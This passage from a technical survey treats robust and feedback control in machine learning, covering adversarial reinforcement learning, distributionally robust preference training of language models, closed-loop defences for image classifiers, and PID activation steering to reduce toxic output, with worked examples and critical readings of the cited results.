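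Taking turns can fail even in a linear loop where each player finds its best response exactly. Suppose γ = 1.3, a bound the controller k = 1.2 easily meets, and the disturber starts with w = 0.3x. The controller's best response is k = 1.5, because 1.2 + 0.3 − 1.5 = 0. Without the disturbance, this controller gives a multiplier of −0.3 and a gain of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. This gain is above γ, so the disturber has no best response and its training diverges.

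A stronger opening disturbance causes a worse failure. Against w = 1.1x, the best controller is k = 2.3, but it works only while that disturbance is present. When the disturbance stops, the multiplier is −1.1 and the loop diverges. With γ = 2 and a milder starting disturbance of w = 0.3x, the alternation does converge, with k going from 1.5 to 1.08 to 1.24 and then settling at 1.2. Success therefore depends on both γ and the starting disturbance.

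### Adversaries in reinforcement learning

According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), J. Morimoto and K. Doya introduced the H-infinity game to reinforcement learning in 2005 as "robust reinforcement learning". Their method learned a controller, a disturber and an estimate of future reward without a model of the plant. Pinto and colleagues extended it to deep networks in a method called RARL.

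They started from the idea that errors in a model act like extra forces. For instance, if a floor has more friction than the simulator assumes, the extra friction acts as a force against the direction of motion. In the running example, a plant coefficient of 1.4 instead of 1.2 has the same effect as a disturbance w = 0.2x. A controller that withstands every force up to some size should therefore withstand model errors equivalent to those forces.

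Pinto and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated robots. The controller and the adversary each had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The adversary pushed on chosen points, such as the feet of a walking robot, and its reward was the negative of the controller's. Training alternated between updating the controller for a number of rounds with the adversary fixed and updating the adversary with the controller fixed. They trained 50 controllers per task from different random starts. The table shows the reward of the best controller for each task, tested without an adversary.

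| Robot | Ordinary training | Training with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

The best controllers improved by 7% and 8% on two robots and were about 1% worse on two others. The average over all 50 controllers was higher on each of the four harder tasks. These gains are surprising given control theory, where robustness usually reduces performance somewhat under normal conditions. One possible explanation is that the controller learned faster from the difficult situations the adversary supplied. Pinto and colleagues compare the method to training on hard examples.

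The controllers were also tested after training with different robot masses and ground friction. For most combinations, the Hopper and HalfCheetah controllers trained with an adversary earned clearly more reward than the ordinary ones. The adversary had never changed either quantity, so this supports the idea that forces can substitute for model errors during training. But the result doesn't show how the controllers would perform under the worst combination of errors.

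The result also depends on how strong the adversary is. A very strong adversary can always make the controller fail, and Pinto and colleagues warn that large forces make learning unstable.

### Making the adversary pay

RARL limits the adversary's largest force but doesn't penalise smaller ones, so the adversary has no incentive to use less force than the limit allows. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) restores the penalty from the H-infinity game. Its adversary maximises the controller's cost minus η² times the size of the disturbance, where η plays the role of γ. The cost is a distance from the target, and neither it nor the disturbance is squared, so the resulting limit is not the usual limit on energy gain. A third network learns a Lyapunov function, and training pushes the controller to make this function decrease.

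Han and colleagues tested their controller on a pole balanced on a cart. During training, disturbances were at most 5 and control signals at most 20. They report that the trained controller could recover from sudden pushes of four to six times the largest control signal, while the alternatives, including RARL and two conventional controllers that had the correct model of the cart, almost always failed. Their controller also rarely dropped the pole when they varied the pole's length between 0.2 and 2.0, although it had trained only on a length of 0.5.

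The stability guarantee in the title is harder to establish than these results. The theorem requires an inequality to hold for every disturbance up to a given size, but training checks it only on samples from one learned disturber. The theorem therefore gives a reason to train this way, but it doesn't prove that the finished controller is stable.

A fixed charge also has to suit the task, because one that is too low lets the disturbance grow and one that is too high suppresses it. Lee and Lee avoid choosing a charge by dividing the controller's accumulated cost C by the accumulated energy D of the disturbance. The controller minimises the ratio C/D, and the adversary maximises it. Taking the logarithm gives the adversary's gradient:

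∇C/C − ∇D/D

The adversary therefore benefits from a change only if it raises the cost by a larger percentage than it raises the energy. For example, a stronger push that adds 10% to the cost and 20% to the energy lowers the adversary's score. The controller is still updated in the direction that reduces C, so the ratio affects the controller only by changing which disturbances it is trained on.

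As defined, the ratio C/D grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks to zero, because the random starting position causes some cost even without a disturbance. In the implementation, Lee and Lee add 1 to each denominator to keep the updates from becoming too large. This also seems to remove the adversary's incentive to reduce the disturbance to zero.

The researchers trained seven types of controller on two pendulum tasks, with 20 random starts for each type. During training, the adversaries could push with a force of at most 2.5. For the tests, the researchers removed the adversary and either applied a constant sideways force or changed the masses. The table gives the average cost for a single pendulum, where lower is better.

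| Training | No force | Force of 6 | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Cost-to-disturbance ratio | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

The ratio method did not help much here. RARL and ordinary training did better under the large force, and training with random masses did better when the masses changed, as expected, since its training range covered the test range. Most differences between the ratio method and the best alternative were not statistically significant.

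On a double pendulum, where a fall ends the trial, the ratio method did much better than the alternatives. Under a force of 4, its controllers fell in 8% of trials and had an average cost of 2.63. The other controllers in the main comparison fell in 54% to 100% of trials, and RARL, the best of the alternatives on cost, averaged 5.13. Training with random forces was not enough to explain the result, since controllers trained that way had a cost of 2.54 under a force of 2, compared with 0.62 for the ratio method.

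The advantage nearly disappeared under a force of 6, above the training limit of 5. The ratio method's controllers fell in 78% of trials at that force, and the difference between their cost and RARL's was only marginally significant. When the upper link had twice its normal mass and the lower link had half, the ratio method's cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for a method that trains against altered control signals. Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary matters most where an unrestrained one would do the most damage. This fits the results from both tasks, but two tasks are too few to confirm it.

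### Adversarial training as a control problem

For image classifiers, the adversary usually changes the input image by up to a fixed distance, and training minimises the loss on the changed images. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a control problem with a finite number of time steps. The layers are the time steps, the activations are the state and the weights are the control inputs. The adversary acts only once, by disturbing the initial state. The paper calls this a special case of H-infinity control, although the weights are the same for every image and can't react to the disturbance as a feedback controller would.

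The control view led to a faster training method called YOPO. An ordinary adversary improves its change to the image in several small steps, and each step requires a backward pass through the whole network to compute a gradient. But the change enters the network only through the first layer, so its gradient is the first layer's derivative multiplied by a vector p, which describes how the loss depends on that layer's output. YOPO computes p with one full backward pass and reuses it for n steps, each of which needs only the first layer's derivative. It repeats this process m times.

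As the image changes, the stored p becomes less accurate. Seidman and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. One term shrinks as the total number of steps, mn, increases, and the other grows with (n − 1)². For a fixed number of full passes, adding steps can therefore help at first and then make training worse.

The proof requires smooth activations, which rules out ReLU, and a loss that is strongly concave in the change to the image. Strong concavity means the loss curves downwards in every direction, so it has a single peak. Even the standard loss of a linear classifier fails this condition, because it curves upwards as the input changes. Penalizing the adversary for the size of its change, as the H-infinity game does, would make a smooth loss concave if the penalty were large enough. Without such a penalty, the proof probably doesn't apply to most networks in use.

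### Why an adversary can miss the worst case

No disturbance causes more loss than the worst one, so the loss an adversary causes is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A certificate gives an upper bound. The two bounds were close for one recurrent network in the previous section, but most adversarial training has no certificate, so nobody knows how much higher the worst-case loss is than the loss the adversary found.

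Training can make the true worst case worse because it reduces only the loss the adversary finds. Suppose that, in the running example, the adversary has learned only to flip the sign of its disturbance at every step. With k = 0.7, the loop multiplies this disturbance by 0.67, although the loop's worst-case gain is 2. Training against this adversary lowers k, since weaker feedback amplifies fast disturbances less. At k = 0.3, the measured amplification falls to 0.53, but the loop now amplifies a constant disturbance tenfold, making the true worst case five times as bad.

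A better test is to train a new adversary against the finished controller, as Pinto and colleagues did. The new adversary can exploit weaknesses that appeared late in training, but it can still miss the worst case. Lee and Lee state that their ratio, which uses one learned adversary, gives no formal H-infinity guarantee. Proving a bound takes a separate verification step, like the one Junnarkar and colleagues ran after adversarially training their pendulum controller.

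### Uncertainty sets over data

The adversary can also choose the data distribution, an approach called distributionally robust optimisation. It comes from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that studies decisions under uncertain data, rather than from control engineering. It uses the same min-max form but involves no feedback loop, so its results do not cover stability.

The uncertainty set contains every distribution within some distance of the training data. The Wasserstein distance is roughly the average distance the examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. As Seidman and colleagues point out, moving every example by at most ε changes the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at most ε. Adversarial training on images therefore covers some of the distributions in a Wasserstein set.

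The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the proportions of the examples change. If P is the training distribution and Q another one, it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(z) ln( Q(z)/P(z) )

where the sum runs over all examples z. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on 90% of cases and 1.0 on the other 10%. Its average loss is 0.28. Now let the adversary choose any distribution with a KL divergence of at most ρ, the radius of the set. It does most harm by increasing the share q of difficult cases until

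q ln(q/0.1) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.9) = ρ

The worst-case loss is then 0.2 + 0.8q.

| Radius ρ | Share of difficult cases | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 14.5% | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 49.5% | 0.60 |
| 2.3 | 100% | 1.00 |

This changes which model training selects. A second model might have a loss of 0.3 on the common cases and 0.5 on the difficult ones. Its average loss is 0.32, compared with 0.28 for the first model, so ordinary training would select the first. But with a radius of 0.1, the second model's worst-case loss is 0.35, compared with 0.41 for the first. Training against the worst case selects the second model once the radius exceeds about 0.02.

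More generally, the worst distribution multiplies each example's weight by a factor proportional to e^(loss/τ), where τ is called the temperature. A small τ concentrates the weight on the examples with the highest loss. In the example, a radius of 0.1 corresponds to a τ of about 0.70. The temperature is also the penalty per unit of KL divergence in the adversary's objective, so it has the same role as γ² in the H-infinity game.

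### Robust preference training of language models

Developers often train language models on preferences, for which a person or another model marks the better of two responses to a prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on these choices with the loss −ln σ(s), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The score s measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The loss falls from 0.69 at s = 0 to 0.13 at s = 2.

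A model's users may have different preferences from the people who provided the data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore minimise the worst-case DPO loss over a Wasserstein or KL set. They can't search every distribution in either set, so they use approximations. The Wasserstein version, WDPO, adds a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the example, similar to penalising a local Lipschitz constant. The KL version, KLDPO, multiplies each example's weight by the exponential factor above.

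Xu and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples n grows, the parameters learned by robust versions of DPO approach the best robust parameters with an error that shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4). The corresponding rate for ordinary DPO is n^(−1/2). Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust versions and four times as much for ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could close this gap. The results hold for models whose probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features, so they don't directly cover a language model whose features also change in training.

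One experiment trained GPT-2, an early language model, on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. Ordinary DPO's performance fell sharply as the preferences changed, while both robust versions of DPO stayed stable. Another experiment trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of goals such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust versions scored higher than ordinary DPO on all five test goals, including three not used in training.

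Larger Llama models gave more mixed results on general benchmarks. With 8 billion parameters, KLDPO scored higher than DPO on following instructions (0.75 versus 0.62) and mathematics (0.22 versus 0.03), but lower on multistep reasoning (0.36 versus 0.44). These benchmarks don't test how well a model handles a change in preferences. The comparison also lacks scores from before preference training, so we can't tell whether KLDPO improved the model or only harmed it less than DPO did.

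For some of these models, Xu and colleagues set the temperature τ to 0.005. Under their formula, an example whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's then gets e^20, or almost 500 million, times as much weight. If the program followed the formula, each update depended almost entirely on the example with the highest loss. This is far from the moderate reweighting in the worked example, and the benefits may have had a different cause.

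Giving more weight to high losses is also risky when some labels are wrong. In the worked example, the difficult 10% might be a neglected group of users or a set of mislabelled comparisons. The KL set treats both the same way, so it would raise the share of mislabelled comparisons to 26%. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, try to prevent this with DoRA, which trains classifiers to estimate how closely each response resembles those that people prefer. DoRA then gives less weight to examples with low estimates, even if their loss is high.

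On a standard set of conversations, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a win rate of 75.4% with DoRA and 72.9% with ordinary DPO. A Mistral model of similar size reached 75.4% with DoRA, 74.8% with DPO and 77.8% with an existing method that corrects for flipped labels. The uncertainties were about 1 to 2 percentage points, so the evidence for an improvement over DPO is weak for Mistral and somewhat better for Llama. The classifiers can also reproduce any bias in the responses they learned to treat as good.

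### Doubting the labels

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, leave the prompts and responses as they are and let the adversary change only the labels. Their data rank several responses to each prompt, and the adversary may shift up to a fraction ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to others. The worst-case loss is then exactly

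(1 − ρ) × loss on the observed ranking + ρ × loss on the worst ranking

The worst ranking is always the reverse of the model's current one, so the program can find it by sorting the four responses by score instead of trying all 24 possible rankings. Unlike a learned adversary, this calculation finds the true maximum.

With only two responses and ρ below 0.5, the loss is smallest when the model gives the preferred response a probability of 1 − ρ of winning the comparison. A radius ρ of 0.05 therefore limits the model's confidence to 95%. At 0.5 or above, the loss is smallest when the model favours neither response. The method makes the model less confident in its labels but can't correct wrong ones.

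Wu and colleagues tested the method by corrupting the training rankings of Qwen3 models. They either swapped the two neighbouring responses with the closest ratings or moved a poor response to the top. The table shows how well the 8-billion-parameter model's rankings agreed with correct ones on new prompts. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The methods in the last three columns use whole rankings, while DPO and KLDPO use pairs of responses.

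| Training rankings | DPO | KLDPO | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Close pair swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Poor response on top in 40% | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Poor response on top in all | 0.039 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Using whole rankings helped in every row, even without robustness. A radius of 0.05 slightly reduced agreement when the rankings were correct and increased it when they were corrupted, but two of the three increases are below 0.01 and the table has no error bars. In every row, a radius of 0.10 was worse than no robustness.

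### Choosing the radius

These results depend heavily on the radius, and Wu and colleagues list the need to tune it as a limitation. In a separate experiment, the model generated four responses to each prompt and a reward model ranked them for training. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's responses with good ones from the dataset, and preferred the trained model's in 23.8% of cases with ρ = 0, 28.9% with ρ = 0.05 and 25.8% with ρ = 0.10. Tuning the radius requires test data that resemble the conditions of use, and developers often lack such data.

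If the only uncertainty comes from having too few comparisons, statistical methods can determine how large the uncertainty set should be. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) use KL divergence to define a set around the estimated probability that people prefer one response to another. They suggest making the set large enough to contain all statistically plausible probabilities, or letting experts choose its size.

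Suppose 52% of comparisons favour response A over response B. A KL radius of 0.0032 includes a true preference of 48%, which would reverse the result. If the true figure were 48%, the chance of observing 52% or more in n independent comparisons would be at most e^(−0.0032n). This bound falls below 5% at about 940 comparisons. A developer with 200 comparisons would need a larger radius, and robust training would then favour A little, if at all.

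Ahmed and colleagues look for a model whose responses win as often as possible against any competitor, under the least favourable preferences in the set. If the set contains the true preferences, the solution guarantees a minimum win rate. Finding the worst case is computationally hard, so they solve a substitute problem whose value never exceeds the true worst-case value by more than a small error that the user can set. This approximation is pessimistic, whereas an incomplete search by a learned adversary makes a model look safer than it is.

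Ahmed and colleagues found in their experiments that language models acting as judges preferred the robust model's summaries to those from a non-robust version in five of six configurations. They state that these experiments do not verify the guarantee.

More comparisons reduce only sampling error. A developer can't use them to determine how far future users' preferences will differ from those in the data, so a radius based on sample size may be much too small for a new group of users.

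Some methods also change the radius during training without the developer noticing. KLDPO, for example, fixes the temperature τ instead of the radius ρ. In the worked example, τ = 0.70 initially gives a radius of 0.1. If training reduces the loss on the difficult cases from 1.0 to 0.5, the same temperature gives a radius of only about 0.01. So the model becomes less protected against a change in proportions as its losses become more equal.

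### Errors that all the data share

Reweighting the data within a KL set can change how often each example occurs, but it can't add an example that has zero probability in the data. If the people who judged the training comparisons mistook length for quality and always chose the longer response, every reweighted version of the data has the same bias. A model that favours long responses can therefore have a low worst-case loss despite this bias.

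In the last row of the table from Wu and colleagues, every training ranking had a poor response at the top, which is close to this situation. KLDPO scored −0.016 and DPO 0.039, so reweighting the examples didn't help. The method that allows for wrong labels did better, at 0.146, but that was less than half its score with correct rankings.

A larger set can include the correct labels, but it doesn't identify them. To cover the possibility that every comparison is wrong, the set must also contain the opposite of each label. In the calculation for two responses, training against the worst case in such a set produces a model that favours neither response.

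Feedback control has the same limitation when a sensor is biased. If the sensor in the running example always reads 0.1 too high, the controller with k = 0.7 holds the state at −0.14 instead of 0. Raising k to 1.2 changes this to −0.12, and the error stays above 0.1 for every k that stabilises the loop. The engineer needs a second measurement that doesn't share the bias, such as a more accurate thermometer. For preference data, the equivalent would be judgements from people who don't make the same mistake, or a check of the responses against facts.

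## Can feedback inside a network cancel a disturbance as it passes through?

Robust training finishes before anyone uses the network, which then applies the same calculation to every input, disturbed or not. Another option is to measure the activations while the network runs and correct them before an error reaches the output.

This means treating depth as time. Each layer is one time step and the activations x(t) are the state, as in the analysis that led to YOPO, so a perturbed input is a disturbed starting state. A controller inside the network adds a correction u(t) that can differ from image to image:

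x(t+1) = F_t(x(t) + u(t))

Here F_t is layer t. In an ordinary network u(t) is always zero.

Correcting the error at every layer can reduce it much more than correcting the input alone. Suppose each of ten layers multiplies an error by 1.3, so that an error of 0.01 in the input grows to 0.14 at the output. Halving the error only at the input reduces the output error to 0.07, while halving it before every layer reduces the output error to about 0.0001.

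### Correcting image classifiers

In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-Loop Control*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) built such a controller for image classifiers. Nobody knows the correct activations for an unfamiliar image, whereas an engineer who wants an aircraft to follow a path knows the path in advance. They therefore assumed that clean images, and the activations they produce, lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The controller uses the distance from this surface as the error.

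They estimated the surface at five points in the network: the input, the output of the first layer and the outputs of three groups of later layers. At each point, they used 5,000 clean training images to fit a function that compresses the activations and reconstructs them. The simpler of the two versions they tried keeps only the directions in which clean data vary most, and the other is a small neural network. If the reconstruction differs from the original, the activations have probably left the surface.

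For each new image, the program looks for corrections that minimize the squared reconstruction errors plus c times the squared size of the corrections. It runs the network forwards, works backwards to find how each correction affects later errors, adjusts all the corrections and repeats. The equations it uses come from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in optimal control. The program runs for 5 to 50 rounds, each taking about as much computation as a training step.

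The networks were residual networks, in which each block adds a change to its input. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022) point out in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* that computers approximate differential equations the same way, step by step, so the comparison between depth and time is especially close.

For linear layers that preserve lengths, a theorem shows that each correction multiplies the part of the error outside the clean-data subspace by c/(1 + c) and leaves the part inside it unchanged. The method therefore can't correct a perturbation that looks like ordinary variation between images. With c = 0.25, the factor is 0.2, so after three layers an error of 1 outside the subspace shrinks to 0.008, while an error of 0.1 inside it is unchanged.

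The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a 20-layer network with ordinary training and the simpler reconstruction. Each limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255. FGSM takes one step along the gradient and PGD takes 20 smaller ones. CW searches for a small change that causes a misclassification, and the manifold attack searches among images that a generative model can produce.

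| Perturbation | Limit 2, uncorrected | Limit 2, corrected | Limit 8, uncorrected | Limit 8, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | 24% | 79% | 1% | 78% |
| FGSM | 21% | 56% | 8% | 20% |
| PGD | 0% | 50% | 0% | 11% |
| CW | 8% | 75% | 0% | 76% |

On clean images, the corrections reduced accuracy from 92% to 88%. Correcting all five points worked much better than correcting only the input. Under PGD with a limit of 2, the difference was 43 percentage points.

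The CW results suggest that these tests were too easy. Accuracy with the corrections was no lower at a limit of 8 than at 2, even though an attacker with a larger limit has more options. CW tends to stop just after the original network makes a mistake, so even a slight correction probably reverses the mistake.

### Attackers who know about the correction

Chen and colleagues did not test an attack designed against their own controller. They argued that such an attack would need a perturbation with no reconstruction error at any layer, and that finding one would be extremely hard. But the attacker only needs the classification to be wrong after the correction, even if some reconstruction error remains.

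Researchers already had reason to doubt defences that hadn't been tested this way. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had broken thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though their designers had tried to test them against attackers who knew how the defences worked.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, later ran the missing test with full access to the network and the correction procedure. With a pixel limit of 2, the corrected network's accuracy was 5.6%, compared with 0.0% without correction and 34.5% in the original evaluation. The corrections also made classification 59 times slower. The study covered nine defences that do extra optimisation for each input. None was significantly better than a network with fixed weights, and four weakened a network that was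 already robust.

This is the right test by the standards of robust control, because an H-infinity guarantee covers every disturbance, including one chosen by someone who knows the controller. As a defence against deliberate attacks, the 2021 method is now mainly of historical interest. It may still help against accidental disturbances, since Croce and colleagues note promising results for related methods on ordinary image corruptions.

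### Steering as proportional control

Activation steering applies a simpler correction to language models. Researchers collect two sets of text that differ in one property, such as toxic and harmless text, and average the activations for each set at every layer. Subtracting the toxic average from the harmless one at layer t gives a steering vector r(t). When the model runs, the program adds αr(t) to that layer's activations, which should make toxic output less likely.

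Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that this is proportional control, in which the correction is a constant multiple of the error. The harmless average is the setpoint (the value the controller aims for), r(t) is the error and α is the gain. The controller u = −kx in the first section has the same form, with a setpoint of zero.

Whether steering involves feedback depends on how researchers compute the steering vectors. ActAdd, an early method, uses averages from the unsteered model, so the vector for layer 10 does not reflect the corrections at layers 1 to 9. The sequential version of a later method, Mean-AcT, corrects one layer, measures the error remaining at the next layer, and computes that layer's vector from it.

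### The error that proportional control leaves

Suppose a single number e(t) describes the error at layer t, and it changes according to

e(t+1) = (0.8 − K)e(t) + 0.1

Without steering (K = 0), each layer keeps 80% of the error and a constant disturbance adds 0.1. Steering changes the multiplier on the error from 0.8 to 0.8 − K, so the error settles at 0.1/(0.2 + K), which is 0.5 for K = 0 and 0.143 for K = 0.5. Raising K further reduces the error, but just below K = 1.8 it still settles at about 0.05, after a long oscillation. Above K = 1.8, the multiplier falls below −1 and the error diverges.

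No proportional gain can bring the error to zero. If the error were zero, the correction would be zero too, and nothing would offset the disturbance of 0.1.

Integral action solves this by also subtracting K_i s(t), where s(t) is the sum of all earlier errors. The sum stops changing only when the error is zero. By then it has reached 0.1/K_i, so the integral term subtracts exactly 0.1. The table shows the error for K = 0.5 and a starting error of 1.

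| Layer | K_i = 0 | K_i = 0.01 | K_i = 0.1 | K_i = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.166 | 0.149 | −0.004 | −0.514 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 0.121 | −0.068 | −0.345 |
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.110 | −0.034 | 0.105 |
| 26 | 0.143 | 0.087 | −0.001 | 0.008 |

A high integral gain makes the error overshoot, because the sum of past errors is still large when the error first reaches zero. With K_i = 0.4, the error falls to −0.54 at layer 4. Above K_i = 0.7, the error diverges.

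A derivative term can reduce the overshoot by responding to how fast the error is changing. In this example, a derivative gain of 0.2 limits the overshoot to 0.49. Raising the gain to 1 lowers the first overshoot to 0.35 but makes the loop unstable.

### PID Steering and its theorem

PID Steering, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, uses all three terms:

u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i Σ e(j) + K_d (e(t) − e(t−1))

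where the sum runs over the layers before t. Here e(t) is the vector of average errors over pairs of prompts. To analyse the method, they approximate each layer by its slope at the target activations, which gives

e(t+1) = A(t)e(t) − A(t)u(t) + w(t)

A(t) is the average slope of layer t. The disturbance w(t) occurs because the layer responds differently to different prompts. In the example above, A = 0.8, and the gains K and K_i are 0.8 times the gains in these formulas.

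The theorem assumes that w(t) is bounded and that, at every layer, M bounds the gain of A(t) and q bounds the gain of A(t)(1 − K_p). According to the theorem, proportional and integral control together are input-to-state stable if q < 1 and q + MK_i < 1. This means that the effect of the starting error dies out and a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded error. The theorem's other conclusions are that some positive K_d preserves this property and that the integral term cancels whatever part of the disturbance the corrections can reach. By another theorem, the derivative term doesn't increase the first overshoot.

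Nguyen and colleagues' stability proof contains a sign error. It bounds the error and its running sum with the matrix [q, MK_i ; 1, 1], whose determinant is q − MK_i, but the proof uses q + MK_i. With the correct sign, one eigenvalue exceeds 1 for every positive K_i, so the bound grows from layer to layer and doesn't prove stability.

The stated conditions are also insufficient. For example, if A is the single number −0.5, with K_p = 0 and K_i = 0.2, then q + MK_i is 0.6, which satisfies the theorem's conditions, but the error eventually grows by about 6% per layer. The layer reverses the sign of the correction, so the accumulated sum pushes the error the wrong way. A bound on gain can't rule this out because gain doesn't depend on sign.

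If A is a positive constant, as in the worked example, the conditions do guarantee stability. Nguyen and colleagues report evidence that layers preserve the sign of the error along its initial direction, so the failure may be uncommon in practice. A proof for a real model, for example one using a Lyapunov function, would have to cover every direction and allow the layers to differ.

### Results on toxic text

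Nguyen and colleagues applied PID Steering to Mean-AcT and tested it on 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic continuations. The table gives the percentage of outputs rated toxic by a trained classifier and by a language model, averaged over ten runs. Most of the baselines also shift activations along learned directions, while AURA weakens neurons associated with toxic text.

| Method | Gemma2-2B, classifier | Gemma2-2B, judge | Llama3-8B, classifier | Llama3-8B, judge |
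|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 13.42 | 5.80 | 15.00 |
| ActAdd | 3.96 | 13.43 | 5.57 | 15.73 |
| AURA | 2.12 | 9.04 | 1.90 | 8.12 |
| CAA | 1.20 | 5.35 | 1.82 | 6.70 |
| ITI-C | 0.74 | 5.36 | 1.60 | 6.53 |
| Mean-AcT | 1.12 | 5.20 | 1.78 | 6.56 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.95 | 5.37 | 1.87 | 6.55 |
| Linear-AcT, sequential | 1.00 | 4.13 | 1.68 | 6.47 |
| Mean-AcT, sequential | 0.68 | 3.23 | 1.21 | 5.09 |
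| PID Steering | 0.51 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 4.36 |

PID Steering had the lowest toxicity in every column. It reduced toxicity about eightfold by the classifier's scores, but by the judge's scores only 4.6-fold on Gemma and 3.4-fold on Llama. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 53.1% to 51.3% on Gemma and from 65.3% to 64.5% on Llama.

The fairest comparison is with sequential Mean-AcT, which lacks only the integral and derivative terms. On Gemma, the classifier flagged about 5 outputs per 1,000 as toxic with PID Steering and 7 without the extra terms. This difference is smaller than the reported spread of about 2 per 1,000, and the other three differences are also close to their spreads. The differences were clearer with a second judging model, where adding the terms lowered toxicity from 3.70% to 3.40% on Gemma and from 5.73% to 4.90% on Llama. The extra terms probably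 help, but most of the reduction in toxicity comes from proportional steering.

The reason for the improvement is less certain. The integral term makes the total correction stronger as well as more persistent, so a larger proportional gain might have had a similar effect. In a sweep over the gains on Gemma2-2B, toxicity fell sharply as K_i rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off. This fits the control explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the improvement came only from a stronger correction.

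### A few dozen layers

A theorem about the error in the limit is of little use for a network with only a few dozen layers, such as Gemma2-2B with 26 or Llama3-8B with 32. A useful guarantee would bound the error at the last layer. In the worked example, the error would eventually reach zero with a K_i of either 0.1 or 0.01, but by layer 26 it is nearly zero with 0.1 and still 0.087 with 0.01.

The behaviour of real models over this depth is harder to establish. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrate all three kinds of control on a 150-layer model with random weights. Proportional control leaves a lasting error, the integral term removes it after a large overshoot, and the derivative term reduces the overshoot. They also plot the errors for a trained Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. However, the random model is several times deeper than the models in the toxicity tests, so the controller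 has many more layers in which to settle.

Integral action also relies on a roughly constant disturbance. If the disturbance in the example grew by 0.01 per layer, a K_i of 0.1 would leave a lasting error of 0.1. Every layer of a language model has different weights, so both A(t) and w(t) can keep changing. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the error reaches zero only if both settle. Steering can also change w(t), because the same correction affects prompts differently, whereas the theorem treats w(t) as an external signal.

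### Feedback on averages

The feedback in PID Steering happens while researchers compute the steering vectors from averages over training prompts. With additive methods such as Mean-AcT, the program then adds the same vectors for every new prompt, so a prompt that starts with a larger error than average doesn't get a larger correction.

In the worked example, the difference between one prompt's error and the average shrinks by 20% per layer with or without steering. If the layers amplified errors instead, this difference would grow whatever the values of K_p, K_i and K_d. The classifier controller did compute a new correction for each input, but that wasn't enough against informed attackers.

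The analysis also covers only one pass through the layers, not the longer loop from token to token. Diffusion language models revise an answer over many steps. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (*Noise Out, Bias In*, 2026) found that feedback across layers affected these models' answers much less than feedback across revisions did.

Even perfect control would only bring the average activations to the setpoint, which researchers learn from examples. Two prompts with errors of +1 and −1 have an average error of zero, so the controller would leave both uncorrected. A setpoint averaged from harmless text may also reflect the text's subject or style, not just its lack of toxicity. Integral action would then bring the average activations exactly to the wrong target, as it would with the biased sensor in the previous section. Barrier-based steering uses a region in which the activations should stay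 instead of a single target point.

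## Can a language model's output be kept inside a safe region, with a margin?

PID Steering pulls activations towards a target, so it also corrects deviations that do no harm. For safety, it may be enough to keep the system out of a dangerous region and otherwise leave it alone. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare this to collision avoidance in a car, where a filter changes the driver's steering only to prevent a crash. Their filter adjusts the tokens a language model predicts. Others have applied the idea to activations and to the actions of software agents.

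### The barrier condition

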